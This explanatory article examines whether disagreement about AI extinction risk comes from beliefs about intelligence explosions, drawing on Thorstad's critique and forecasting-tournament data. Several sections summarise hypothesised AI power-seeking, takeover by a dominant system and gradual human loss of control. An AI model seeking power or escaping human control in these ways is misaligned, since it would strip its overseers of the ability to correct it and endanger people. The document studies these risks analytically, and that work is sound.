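# Does disagreement about AI extinction risk follow from beliefs about rapid capability growth?

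## The claim under test and what would count as evidence

AI extinction risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) kills everyone or causes a collapse from which humanity cannot recover. In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers, along with the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a statement that ranked the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Estimates of its probability vary widely. One common explanation is that the estimates differ because people disagree about one thing, whether AI will soon begin to improve itself faster than humans can react.

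The belief dates back at least to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. It could build a better successor, which could build a better one still, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". The writer Vernor Vinge later described the same prospect as a singularity, a point beyond which nobody can foresee human history. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, traces today's extinction warnings to Vinge. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, calls the explosion the "foundational premise" of the case for existential risk. His article is a polemic, and its account of what AI systems cannot do stops in November 2025. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) argued that the barriers to algorithmic self-improvement are too high for an explosion,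 so people worried about the ethics of future AI should turn their attention elsewhere.

If these critics are right, the high estimates of extinction risk depend so heavily on one premise, the explosion, that anyone who doubts it can discount the estimates without looking further.

### What Thorstad says depends on the hypothesis

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more careful version of the criticism. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he disputes the three-part claim that the general intelligence of artificial agents will grow through self-improvement, that this growth will accelerate for a sustained period, and that it will end in a break in human history, with machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and in control of what happens to humanity.

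The middle part is a stronger claim than it looks. Intelligence that grew by 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and intelligence that doubled every two years would still take twenty. Most defenders of the hypothesis therefore have in mind hyperbolic growth, which approaches infinity at a finite date. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as Thorstad reports it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousand times its starting level by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

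Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that there will be an intelligence explosion. First, claims this extraordinary need extraordinary evidence. Second, good ideas get harder to find. For example, the number of new drugs that American regulators approved per billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Third, bottlenecks stall most growth processes. Fourth, physical resources run out. Fifth, intelligence rises more slowly than the hardware underneath it, so a thirty-three-millionfold increase in transistor counts over fifty years did not produce anything like a comparable increase in intelligence. Thorstad concludes that defenders of an intelligence explosion have not met their burden of proof, though he does not claim that one is impossible.

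He also grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence. His quarrel is with what happens next.

Thorstad names one argument that depends on the hypothesis, due to Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Its first step is that self-improving AI becomes superintelligent within minutes, or at most within a few years. This speed puts one project ahead of every rival and lets it impose its will on the world. Two further premises concern what such a system would want. The orthogonality thesis holds that high intelligence can go with almost any goal, and the instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, including power. Without the intelligence explosion, the argument no longer gives a reason to expect a single dominant system, and it gives much less reason to think that the system would be strong enough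 to destroy humanity. The two premises about motives don't depend on the explosion.

Thorstad then turns to newer arguments that do without an explosion. He commends the effort and sets them three hurdles:

1. Slower progress gives rivals time to compete and humanity time to react, so the authors need another reason to expect one AI system to dominate.
2. Less extreme abilities, such as hacking, money and social influence, must still add up to the power to end humanity or permanently curtail its prospects. Thorstad points out that even the deliberate use of every existing nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of that.
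3. If the danger lies further off, the authors must explain why people should act now, with safety methods that may not suit the AI of the future.

This is a claim about one argument and about the extra work that its successors must do. It falls well short of El Louadi's.

The obvious reply to the critics comes from those successors. Capable AI systems that plan ahead may seek power because power helps with almost any goal, and humans could lose control to them over decades as well as days. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review this problem as the first of two separate arguments for catastrophic risk. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose report is the best-known version, put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 at roughly 5% and raised his estimate to more than 10% a year later, according to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum,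 *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*.

Thorstad also contests the power-seeking argument, but on different grounds. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he argues that the formal results behind it face five problems. In an October 2025 episode of the podcast Into AI Safety, *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, he recalled that the singularity argument was already losing favour when he wrote his critique, while other arguments and the data behind them were improving.

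Many people who say they can do without the singularity also hold that reducing extinction risk should come before present problems such as poverty. He also argues that this priority requires the risk to be high this century, then fall by four or five orders of magnitude and stay low, since a species that faces a 10% or 20% risk every century has little future to protect. The most popular reason to expect such a fall is that a friendly superintelligence will arrive quickly and remove the other dangers, which again assumes a singularity. This argument may well be right, but it concerns how much good it does to reduce the risk, not how large the risk is.

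### Four beliefs that go by one name

"Rapid capability growth" is a loose phrase. It covers at least four beliefs, and a person can hold some of them without the others.

A timeline is the date by which someone expects AI to reach a stated level, such as matching humans at most intellectual work. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from about that level to far beyond it. Belief in self-improvement, or in an intelligence explosion, is a belief about the cause of this progress, namely that AI does the research that makes AI better and each improvement helps produce the next. Explosive economic growth means that world output grows each year at several times the highest rate on record.

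In 2016 the computer scientist Toby Walsh published a paper arguing against the singularity. In a reply, *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) points out that Walsh doubted runaway growth but did not deny that AI would surpass human intelligence. Someone with Walsh's view could expect superhuman AI within ten years and still reject the idea that runaway growth would follow.

Klainerman, a mathematician writing in October 2026, is a more recent case. He accepts that AI has made extraordinary advances in his own field and expects machines to beat humans at more and more of the tasks that people treat as measures of intelligence. He also accepts that some systems improve parts of themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine repeatedly rewrites its own coding software and tests the changes, and AlphaEvolve has improved algorithms used to train the language model it runs on. But he doubts that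 such pieces will join into a process that keeps itself going without human direction. He compares this to attempts to make life from ordinary chemicals, which have produced many of the components but never a working cell. He also thinks predictions that AI will soon kill everyone are irresponsible, so he is one example of a person who doubts both the explosion and extinction.

An extreme takeoff and self-improvement could each occur without the other. Human engineers might hit on a single insight that carries AI far past human level in one jump, without any self-improvement. Thorstad notes this possibility in an online comment, but calls it harder to defend and says it abandons the traditional basis of the singularity hypothesis. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* describes the most extreme takeoffs as highly improbable, but says it is credible that self-improvement could change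 AI's abilities in a short time and in ways that matter for safety.

Economic growth is the easiest of the four to confuse with the others because, as Thorstad notes, leading theories of growth imply that fast technological progress from AI produces runaway economic growth. He still distinguishes the claim he targets from a family of weaker economic claims that he thinks deserve serious consideration. An economist could expect a boom from cheap AI labour, with roughly human-level systems copied millions of times, without expecting any AI to redesign itself. Conversely, a software researcher could expect AI capabilities to grow explosively inside data centres while construction, permits and supply chains keep world output growing at an ordinary pace for years.

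The claim that AI will improve itself has stronger and weaker versions. In *Rebooting the singularity*, a reply to Thorstad and other sceptics, Tom Davidson of Forethought Research and the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that a weak version of the singularity hypothesis is far easier to defend than a strong one and "nearly as worrisome" for safety. Thorstad responds to arguments of this kind in the podcast interview. He says that a weak singularity hypothesis is an entirely different claim, and that calling it "weak" lets people back out of what they used to say.

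In Davidson and Kirk-Giannini's default model, research effort rises in step with computing power, as if a second copy of an AI researcher were worth as much as a different researcher. One commenter on their announcement objected that identical copies share every blind spot. The reply was that a company that keeps hiring also runs out of good people. That argument is unsettled, but the dispute over terms matters more here. One person can give Thorstad's hypothesis a 2% chance and the weak version 60% without contradiction, so a probability for "the explosion" means little without a definition.

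### Two questions that need different evidence

The claim that high risk estimates rest on belief in an explosion can mean that the argument for high risk needs the premise of an explosion to reach its conclusion. It can also mean that people who accept that premise give higher estimates because they accept it.

Whether an argument for extinction risk requires an intelligence explosion is a separate question from whether people's risk estimates vary with their belief in one. Suppose a reader is convinced by Bostrom's book and puts extinction risk at 20%. The reader later stops expecting an explosion, but works through Carlsmith's report and stays at 20%. Bostrom's argument needed the premise, yet the reader's estimate stayed the same without it. Now suppose that nearly everyone whom Carlsmith persuades also expects an explosion. His argument still wouldn't depend on that premise.

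Philosophers settle the logical question by analyzing arguments, as Thorstad does, since a survey cannot show that an argument is sound. Forecasts bear directly only on the question about people, which is why a particular forecaster wrote down 0.4% or 25%. Analyzing an argument cannot answer that. The critics' claim is usually about people, at least by implication, since it is meant to explain why some estimates are so high.

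Much of the relevant data comes from specialists and superforecasters. Specialists in AI or existential risk know the subject, but most have no measured record of accuracy, and many chose their field because the danger already worried them. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts on questions that resolve within a few years. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, gave that title to roughly the top 2% of its forecasters each year in a tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011. They earned it on questions about elections, conflicts and prices. It is unknown whether their skill carries over to an unprecedented event decades away, because nobody has yet been able to score forecasts of that kind.

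Three tests can tell how far a premise explains the disagreement among such people.

1. Do people with high and low risk estimates differ on the premise? If both sides give an explosion about the same chance, its probability cannot account for the gap between them. If they differ, it might.
2. Across individuals, do the two beliefs rise and fall together? A difference between group averages can hide the fact that, within each group, the people who most expect an explosion are no more worried than their colleagues.
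3. Does a person's risk estimate go up when the person supposes that the premise is true? This calls for a conditional forecast, the probability someone gives to one event on the supposition that another happens. Researchers have collected some real ones about AI.

### The arithmetic of a disagreement

A standard rule of probability connects the tests. Let U be the catastrophe and C the premise, here an intelligence explosion. Then

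P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + P(not C) × P(U|not C)

P(U|C) is the probability of catastrophe if the explosion happens, and P(U|not C) is the probability if it does not. A person's overall estimate is the average of the two, weighted by the chance of an explosion. Two people's estimates can therefore differ because they disagree about how likely C is, how dangerous C would be, or how much danger there is without C. The six people in this table are invented.

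| Person | Chance of an explosion | Risk if it happens | Risk if it does not | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80% | 26% | 1% | 21% |
| Boris | 8% | 26% | 1% | 3% |
| Clara | 50% | 41% | 1% | 21% |
| Daniel | 50% | 5% | 1% | 3% |
| Elena | 10% | 30% | 20% | 21% |
| Felix | 10% | 30% | 0% | 3% |

Each pair has the same 18-point gap, but the overall figures alone don't show where it comes from. For Anna and Boris, who are the kind of people the critics have in mind, it comes entirely from P(C). They agree on how dangerous an explosion would be, and if Boris adopted Anna's estimate of its likelihood, he would also reach her 21%.

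Clara and Daniel agree on how likely an explosion is but disagree about whether humanity would survive it. Evidence on how fast AI improves could change both their estimates of extinction risk without narrowing the gap between them. Proof that an explosion was coming would widen the gap, with their estimates at 41% and 5%. Elena and Felix both think an explosion is unlikely, but Elena worries about the slow loss of control that Carlsmith describes.

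When forecasters suppose the premise true, all six estimates rise. A rise by itself shows only that the person thinks an explosion would increase the risk, not that the premise explains the disagreement. The change in the gap between two forecasters is more informative, but it too must be interpreted carefully. Anna and Boris converge on 26%, as the critics would predict, but Elena and Felix also converge, on 30%, though they never disagreed about the explosion. Only their answers about P(C) distinguish the two pairs.

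The size of the rise can mislead too. A little rearranging of the formula gives

P(U|C) − P(U) = P(not C) × [P(U|C) − P(U|not C)]

Someone who already expects an explosion has a small P(not C), so assuming one can raise their risk estimate only slightly. Anna's estimate rises by 5 points and Boris's by 23, although they hold identical views about what an explosion would do. A small rise from a worried forecaster may mean only that their original estimate already reflected an expected explosion.

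The possibility of an explosion in capabilities also contributes to doubters' estimates of extinction risk. Boris thinks an explosion very unlikely, yet it accounts for about two of the three percentage points in his estimate (8% of 26%). *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the related, more general point that a danger this large merits discussion even for someone who thinks it very unlikely.

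### Why a correlation is weak evidence

The critics' account predicts that people who expect an explosion in AI capabilities will also give high estimates of extinction risk, but so do other accounts. A survey that found this pattern would therefore not show that the critics are right, though they would take it as confirmation.

Greta and Hugo are two more invented people. Greta gives an explosion a 60% chance and puts extinction risk at 20% whether or not it happens. Hugo gives the explosion a 10% chance and puts the risk at 2% either way. A survey of people like them would show a strong correlation between the two beliefs, but neither Greta nor Hugo would change their extinction estimate on learning that an explosion was certain. Each person's general outlook produces both numbers.

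A person's general outlook might shape both their expectations about rapid capability growth and their estimate of extinction risk. Some people expect technology to upend everything, for better and for worse, while others start from the observation that most predicted upheavals never came. Some people assign a probability of 10% or 20% to any strange event they can picture clearly, while a forecaster who usually starts from historical frequencies will give low probabilities to both an intelligence explosion and extinction. Communities matter too. Thorstad credits the singularity hypothesis with a significant effect on effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good, and with helping to shift its giving towards AI. People who came to the subject through that movement probably met both ideas in the same books and from the same friends. Fear of AI may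 also lead someone to believe in an intelligence explosion, because it seems a natural way to explain the fear.

Conditional forecasts avoid part of this problem because they compare two estimates from the same person, which holds that person's outlook fixed. But supposing an explosion also means supposing other things. If the question is about catastrophe before 2100, an explosion in time to cause one requires AI of at least human level to have arrived in time too, which leaves fewer years for safety research and for governments to prepare. A forecaster who goes from 3% to 10% may be responding to that arrival date rather than to how fast AI improves afterwards, and it is impossible to tell which from the two estimates alone.

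## The 2022 tournament: comparing forecasts of AI progress with forecasts of extinction

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where they forecast both how AI would progress and how likely it was to wipe out humanity. Their answers allow a first test of whether worried and unworried people also disagree about rapid capability growth, although the tournament didn't ask about takeoff speed. The two groups disagreed little about near-term capabilities, rather more about timelines and, according to some of the evidence, a great deal about economic growth.

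The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which the economist Ezra Karger runs with Josh Rosenberg and Philip Tetlock, organised the tournament (XPT) and recruited superforecasters and experts in roughly equal numbers. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar 2023), a post written with FRI, lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but it almost certainly reverses the two figures. FRI's full report lists 80 experts (32 on AI, 15 on long-run risks in general, 12 on biological risk, 12 on nuclear risk and 9 on climate), and 88 superforecasters answered the questions about AI risk, more than the post's total of 80.

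Karger described the tournament's four stages in a podcast interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. Next, FRI merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own again. Participants wrote out their reasons at every stage, producing more than five million words in total.

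Every participant had to answer the questions about extinction and catastrophe. FRI also asked 45 shorter-term questions, some about AI progress, but assigned each participant a random selection and let them answer more if they wished. As a result, the medians for AI risk come from about 30 AI experts, while some of the medians for AI progress come from only five.

Forecasts of extinction by 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes, so FRI used reciprocal scoring for forecasts beyond 2030. Participants gave their own estimates and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and were scored on how close those predictions were. FRI also gave prizes for good written arguments. A participant who put extinction risk at 30% could say so and still score well if she knew that most people would say something near 1%. In a companion post on AI risk, Hadshar cites evidence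 that people who predict others' opinions well also tend to be more accurate on short-range questions, but adds that nobody has established the same for forecasts decades ahead.

### The gap in risk estimates

Participants forecast the chance of a catastrophe, in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and of extinction, in which AI wipes humanity out or reduces the population below 5,000. These are the medians at the end of the tournament, with the number of respondents in brackets.

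| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The AI experts' median forecast for catastrophe by 2100 is almost six times the superforecasters', and their median for extinction is about eight times as high. In the interview, Karger at one point gave 6% and 1% for extinction from AI, but those are the medians for extinction from any cause. He also gave 3% and 0.38%, which match the table.

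Neither outcome covers a future in which billions of people survive under AI systems they cannot control, though many writers would call that an existential catastrophe. The superforecasters gave low probabilities but still cared about the risk. When FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to avoid existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

Karger concedes that probabilities this small are hard to elicit. When FRI surveyed the general public, estimates of extinction risk were about six orders of magnitude lower if people answered in odds instead of percentages. Superforecasters are probably less easily swayed because they work with probabilities all the time, and most of the experts already had a view, but the factor of eight is still a rough measure.

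### Forecasts of AI progress

Most of this gap disappears in forecasts of near-term capabilities. FRI asked how well AI would do by 2030 on three benchmarks, MATH (competition mathematics problems), Massive Multitask Language Understanding (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension on long passages). FRI found "little or no separation between the groups", according to its report as quoted on the blog Astral Codex Ten. It concluded that the superforecasters' doubts about AI risk did not come mainly from expecting another "AI winter", a period in which technical progress slows.

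The experts gave earlier dates and higher probabilities for more distant milestones. The table below includes two questions that FRI asked again, or for the first time, in a survey after the tournament. Numbers in brackets show how many people answered, where Hadshar reports this.

| Question | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2030 | 2035 |
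| AI has written three *New York Times* bestsellers | 2038 | 2050 |
| "Advanced AI" exists | 2046 (9) | 2060 (32–34) |
| Bostrom affirms that AGI exists, by 2030 | 9% (5) | 1% (27–32) |
| The same, by 2050 | 46% (5) | 20.5% (27–32) |
| The same, by 2100 | 87% (5) | 74.8% (27–32) |
| AGI by 2070 (later survey) | 20% (23) | 13% (78) |
| World output grows more than 15% in some year by 2100 | 25% (5) | 2.75% (34) |
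| The same (later survey) | 5% (23) | 3% (78) |

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual task humans can. The tournament left it to Bostrom, the philosopher whose argument for an intelligence explosion Thorstad criticises, to judge whether AGI had been achieved. It defined "advanced AI" more concretely, as a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test with judges trying to expose it as a machine, answer expert questions in diverse fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play.

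The groups' median dates for advanced AI were fourteen years apart, which looks modest given how uncertain each group was. The AI experts' 90% range ran from 2029 to 2100, and the superforecasters' ran from 2035 to 2120. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he saw "really remarkable agreement" on AI progress, given how far apart the groups were on risk.

That description fits the benchmarks and the Olympiad but not AGI by 2050, which the AI experts thought more than twice as likely as the superforecasters did. The risk questions stopped at 2100, so AGI that arrived in 2095 would have little time to cause a catastrophe that counts. A forecaster who expects AGI late can therefore give a low estimate of risk without believing that AGI is safe. But both groups thought AGI likely by 2100, the AI experts at 87% and the superforecasters at 75%, and a difference of that size could not by itself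 produce an eightfold gap in their estimates of extinction risk.

The superforecasters also expected slower growth in the computing power behind AI than some well-known researchers did. Their median forecast was that the most expensive training run would cost $35 million by 2024. Hadshar put their answers to several such questions into a model by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates when developers could afford enough computing power to train an AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. The model gave a 20% chance by 2050 with the superforecasters' numbers and 46% with Cotra's own. This comparison uses Cotra as an example of a worried expert, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison with the tournament's AI experts. Still, it suggests that the superforecasters doubted how long the growth in computing power would last, despite the agreement on the 2030 benchmarks.

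### The disagreement about economic growth

The AI experts gave a 25% chance that growth would exceed 15% in a single year by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 2.75%. That rate would be more than twice the highest on record. Karger considers this one of the strongest disagreements outside the risk questions, and thinks it reflects a key mechanism behind the disagreements about risk. He explained that two people can agree about what AI will be able to do and still disagree about whether regulation and gradual adoption will spread its effects over decades.

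If the gap is real, it is good evidence for a version of the critics' claim that takes explosive economic growth as its premise. The gap is about ninefold, close to the eightfold gap in extinction risk.

But the 25% is the median of only five people. In the later survey, 23 AI experts answered the same question, and their median was 5%, hardly more than the superforecasters' 3%. That survey had its own weaknesses, as FRI offered no reward for accuracy and gave participants no chance to discuss their answers. It ran from November 2022 to February 2023, and ChatGPT came out in the first month, which might be expected to raise estimates of growth rather than lower them.

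The survey also asked for the chance of growth above 15% by 2070, under the name "transformative AI". The AI experts' median was 15%, although their median for 2100 was 5%. These answers are inconsistent, because an event cannot be more likely by 2070 than by 2100. The superforecasters made the same mistake on a smaller scale, with 3.8% for 2070 and 3% for 2100. The name may have led people to think about AI when answering the 2070 question and about the history of world output when answering the 2100 question.

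The AI experts gave explosive growth a probability about two to nine times as high as the superforecasters did, depending on the question's wording and who replied. Someone could cite the largest gap (25% against 2.75%) as evidence that belief in explosive growth explains the fear of extinction, or the smallest (5% against 3%) as evidence that it doesn't, but neither comparison deserves much weight.

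Forecasts of AGI were similarly inconsistent across questions. Only about 26% of superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, but about 38% agreed that AGI would arise within fifty years. Among all experts, the figures were 36% and 61%.

### Disagreement about what happens after AGI

In the later survey, FRI asked about the arrival of AGI separately from its danger. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the world as profoundly. FRI first asked how likely AGI was by 2070, then asked people to assume it had arrived by then and give the probability of human extinction by 2100. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median was 1% and the AI experts' was 6%.

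We can roughly compare the groups using the first term of the formula for a person's overall risk, which multiplies the chance of the premise (here, that AGI arrives) by the risk of extinction if it happens. This gives 0.13% for the superforecasters (13% of 1%) and 1.2% for the AI experts (20% of 6%). If the superforecasters adopted the experts' 20% chance that AGI arrives, their figure would rise only to 0.2%. If they instead kept their own 13% and adopted the experts' 6% risk, it would rise to about 0.8%. On these numbers, the groups resemble the invented Clara and Daniel, who agreed about how likely the premise was but disagreed about whether humanity would survive it.

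Medians can't be combined as exactly as one person's probabilities, so the calculation only suggests where most of the gap lies. It also covers when AGI arrives, not how fast AI improves afterward, and a superforecaster who gave 1% may have expected that improvement to be slow.

Hadshar also reads the survey as showing that people's estimates rise when they suppose AGI. Among those who took the survey, the median estimate of AI extinction risk during the tournament was 0.225% for superforecasters and 2% for AI experts. When they supposed AGI, the medians were 1% and 6%, more than four times and three times as high. This reading is doubtful because the questions differed. The tournament asked about extinction caused by AI, while the survey question, as Hadshar quotes it, asked about human extinction without naming a cause. The median tournament estimates for extinction from all causes were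 already 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts, so part or even all of the apparent rise could come from including other causes, such as nuclear war and pandemics.

When asked to suppose growth above 15% by 2070 instead, the superforecasters again put the risk of extinction at 1%, and the AI experts put it at 3%. The experts' estimate was about half what they gave for a world with AGI, which is surprising if explosive growth is what worries them.

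### Short-run forecasts and long-run fears

The comparisons so far are between group medians, but FRI also looked at individuals. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, that the strongest proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts over the long range but not the short range. People's expectations for the next few years were only weakly related to how much AI risk they saw by the end of the century.

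This is evidence against the idea that worried people simply expect faster progress in general. It is weaker evidence against the critics' claim about an intelligence explosion, because an explosion would by definition break with earlier trends. Someone who expects one in 2045 could predict the same benchmark scores for 2030 as a sceptic.

Karger and colleagues offer a psychological explanation. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and do so more freely when no result will soon prove them wrong, as with a forecast about 2100 rather than 2024. They also found that the strongest proponents overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk would be. The data fit this explanation, but they also fit a sincere disagreement about what AI will do once it exceeds human abilities, which near-term questions don't address.

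In Hadshar's comparison, the fifth of each group who best predicted others' answers, as measured by reciprocal scoring, gave lower risk estimates than the group as a whole. The top 16 superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.088% for extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The top five AI experts gave a median of 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. For catastrophe, the same five gave 3%, compared with 12% for all AI experts.

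The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports no correlation between beliefs about existential risk and short-run accuracy on the questions that had come due. Superforecasters did outscore the experts on reciprocal scoring, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a small social group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. A person with unusual views who assumes that others share them will score badly on reciprocal scoring, even if the views are correct.

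### What the group medians leave open

A group's median forecasts for AI progress and extinction may be based on answers from different people. Twenty-nine AI experts estimated the risk of extinction, but only nine of them gave a date for advanced AI and five answered the question about Bostrom. If those five were the least worried of the 29, their timelines would not be evidence of what the more worried experts believed. Even if all 29 had answered every question, the two medians would not show whether the experts who gave the earliest dates also gave the highest risk estimates.

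The medians also don't show how much the experts disagreed. During the tournament, the standard deviation of the superforecasters' answers about when Bostrom would affirm AGI fell by 42%, while the AI experts' roughly tripled. There were only five experts, so one person changing their answer might account for the increase, but their 46% for 2050 is still the median of answers that had grown further apart.

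The critics care most about how fast AI would go from human level to far beyond it, and whether it would improve itself, but the tournament had no question about either. Astral Codex Ten guesses that the superforecasters gave only about even odds to superintelligence following AGI, and argues that this would be enough to explain their lower estimates of catastrophe without any extra optimism about safety. The guess draws on forecasts from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and on the author's own judgement, and the tournament's data can't confirm it or rule it out.

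In Hadshar's summary of the teams' written arguments, the debates about catastrophe and extinction centred on whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time and whether it had any plausible means of killing nearly everyone. Self-improvement came up both as a way for AI to acquire such means and as a reason it might advance very suddenly. Some teams added that a fast takeoff would leave few chances to make AI safe and would make it hard for people to stay in control. The sceptics argued mainly that killing everyone would be logistically difficult, because millions of people live in remote places and AI would have little reason to put in the effort of hunting them down. Someone could hold these doubts and still expect AI capabilities to grow explosively.

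Forecasts about nuclear war suggest a different explanation, because they show a similar gap that beliefs about the speed of AI progress can hardly explain. Experts on nuclear risk gave a 0.5% chance that nuclear war would cause extinction by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.07%, a ratio of about seven, close to the ratio for AI. Perhaps people choose to study dangers they already fear, or perhaps superforecasters start from the fact that humanity has survived so far. But the groups gave almost identical answers (about 0.004%) for asteroids and other causes outside human control, where there are long records to consult.

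### Who the experts were and how hard they argued

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote a critical account of the tournament that Astral Codex Ten quotes at length. He thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he dealt with, and he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. If he is right, the label "AI expert" overstates what the experts knew, and their median forecast is weaker evidence of what informed people believed.

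FRI's report describes a stricter selection. FRI approached research labs, university departments and organisations that work on existential risk, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. Several hundred people applied. Two analysts judged their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. Those chosen included well-published researchers from leading AI labs as well as graduate students and generalists from think tanks. McCluskey met only a small fraction of the participants, so both descriptions could be accurate. FRI said the experts were not a representative sample of their fields.

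The experts' social background may explain high risk estimates better than their credentials do. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and 44% had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11%. If belief in explosive growth and fear of extinction went together in this sample, that shared background could be the reason.

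McCluskey also complained that the debate covered too many questions. There were 59, and the organisers asked participants to concentrate on at least 15. He would have preferred to argue about a few central ones, including how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman levels. He also recalled that many superforecasters took recent progress for hype, and he guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact this century came from disagreement about how powerful it would become. His account seems to conflict with FRI's conclusion about the AI winter, but both could be true if superforecasters expected high benchmark scores and did not think such scores would amount to general intelligence, which is how McCluskey reads the results.

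Engagement also fell over the months. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. One participant recalled that people had been working for months by the time the two sides met, and that they didn't have to keep posting. He thought this contributed to the failure to agree, though less than the biases on each side did. Karger and colleagues confirm that neither side materially changed the other's views.

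Karger replies that one can always say people should have engaged more, and that the question is whether more time would have brought their views closer. He points to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which reports on a follow-up in April and May 2023 with eleven worried and eleven sceptical participants. He says they spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on AI alone and largely came to understand each other's arguments, but their estimates hardly converged.

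## Conditional forecasts: does supposing rapid growth change the risk estimate?

The tournament compared people's forecasts of AI progress with their forecasts of extinction. FRI's 2023 follow-up examined how the extinction forecasts depended on the progress forecasts. Eleven people on each side of the dispute said how their risk estimates would change if certain events happened.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024) explains the method with an example close to the critics' claim. In it, two groups disagree about how soon AI will write code that improves itself, but agree that this would put humanity in serious danger. Once both suppose that AI is improving itself, their risk estimates should match. When the participants answered a question of this kind, the worried group's median estimate was 30% and the other group's was 0.21%.

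### Two groups chosen because they disagreed

FRI recruited the skeptic group from people in the tournament who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and whose written reasoning had impressed the researchers or other participants. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts.

For the concerned group, FRI wanted people likely to put the risk above 10%. It began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, then looked more widely for AI safety researchers and for generalists who knew the subject well. Several members of the group had good public track records on short-run forecasts.

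Everyone estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse, beginning before 2100, that keeps the population below one million or annual world output below $1 trillion for at least a million years.

The participants then argued for eight weeks on an online forum and in video calls. Every two weeks, each person had a call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and looked for events that might change their minds. The skeptics also read a series of essays on AI risk by Holden Karnofsky and questioned outside specialists. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, so Karger's later recollection of 50 to 100 hours fits the skeptics better.

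The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. At the end, the least worried member of the concerned group (2.4%) was still above the most worried skeptic (2%). Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three attributed the change to policy responses to AI rather than the skeptics' arguments. One of them lowered their estimate from 60% to 30%, partly because the public and leading figures in the field had begun to take the danger seriously.

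Such small changes in belief are not unusual when opponents do research together. In a survey of scholars for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of respondents reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) is a peer-reviewed account of the FRI study, published in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

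The strict definition accounts for only part of the gap. FRI also asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned group's median was 32% and the skeptics' was 1%.

### How FRI measured a crux

FRI called a question a crux if its answer would change someone's risk estimate by a lot on average, weighting each answer by how likely it is. People often use the word more loosely, for an event that would change their mind dramatically even if they think it will almost certainly never happen. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 candidate cruxes. FRI turned 33 of them into questions that participants answered in about ten minutes each, and four into questions that they worked on for about an hour.

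For each question, participants gave their probability that an event, C, would happen and their probability of catastrophe, U, if it did. FRI didn't ask for the probability of catastrophe if C did not happen, but calculated it from each person's other answers, using the rule that an overall estimate is the weighted average of the two conditional estimates.

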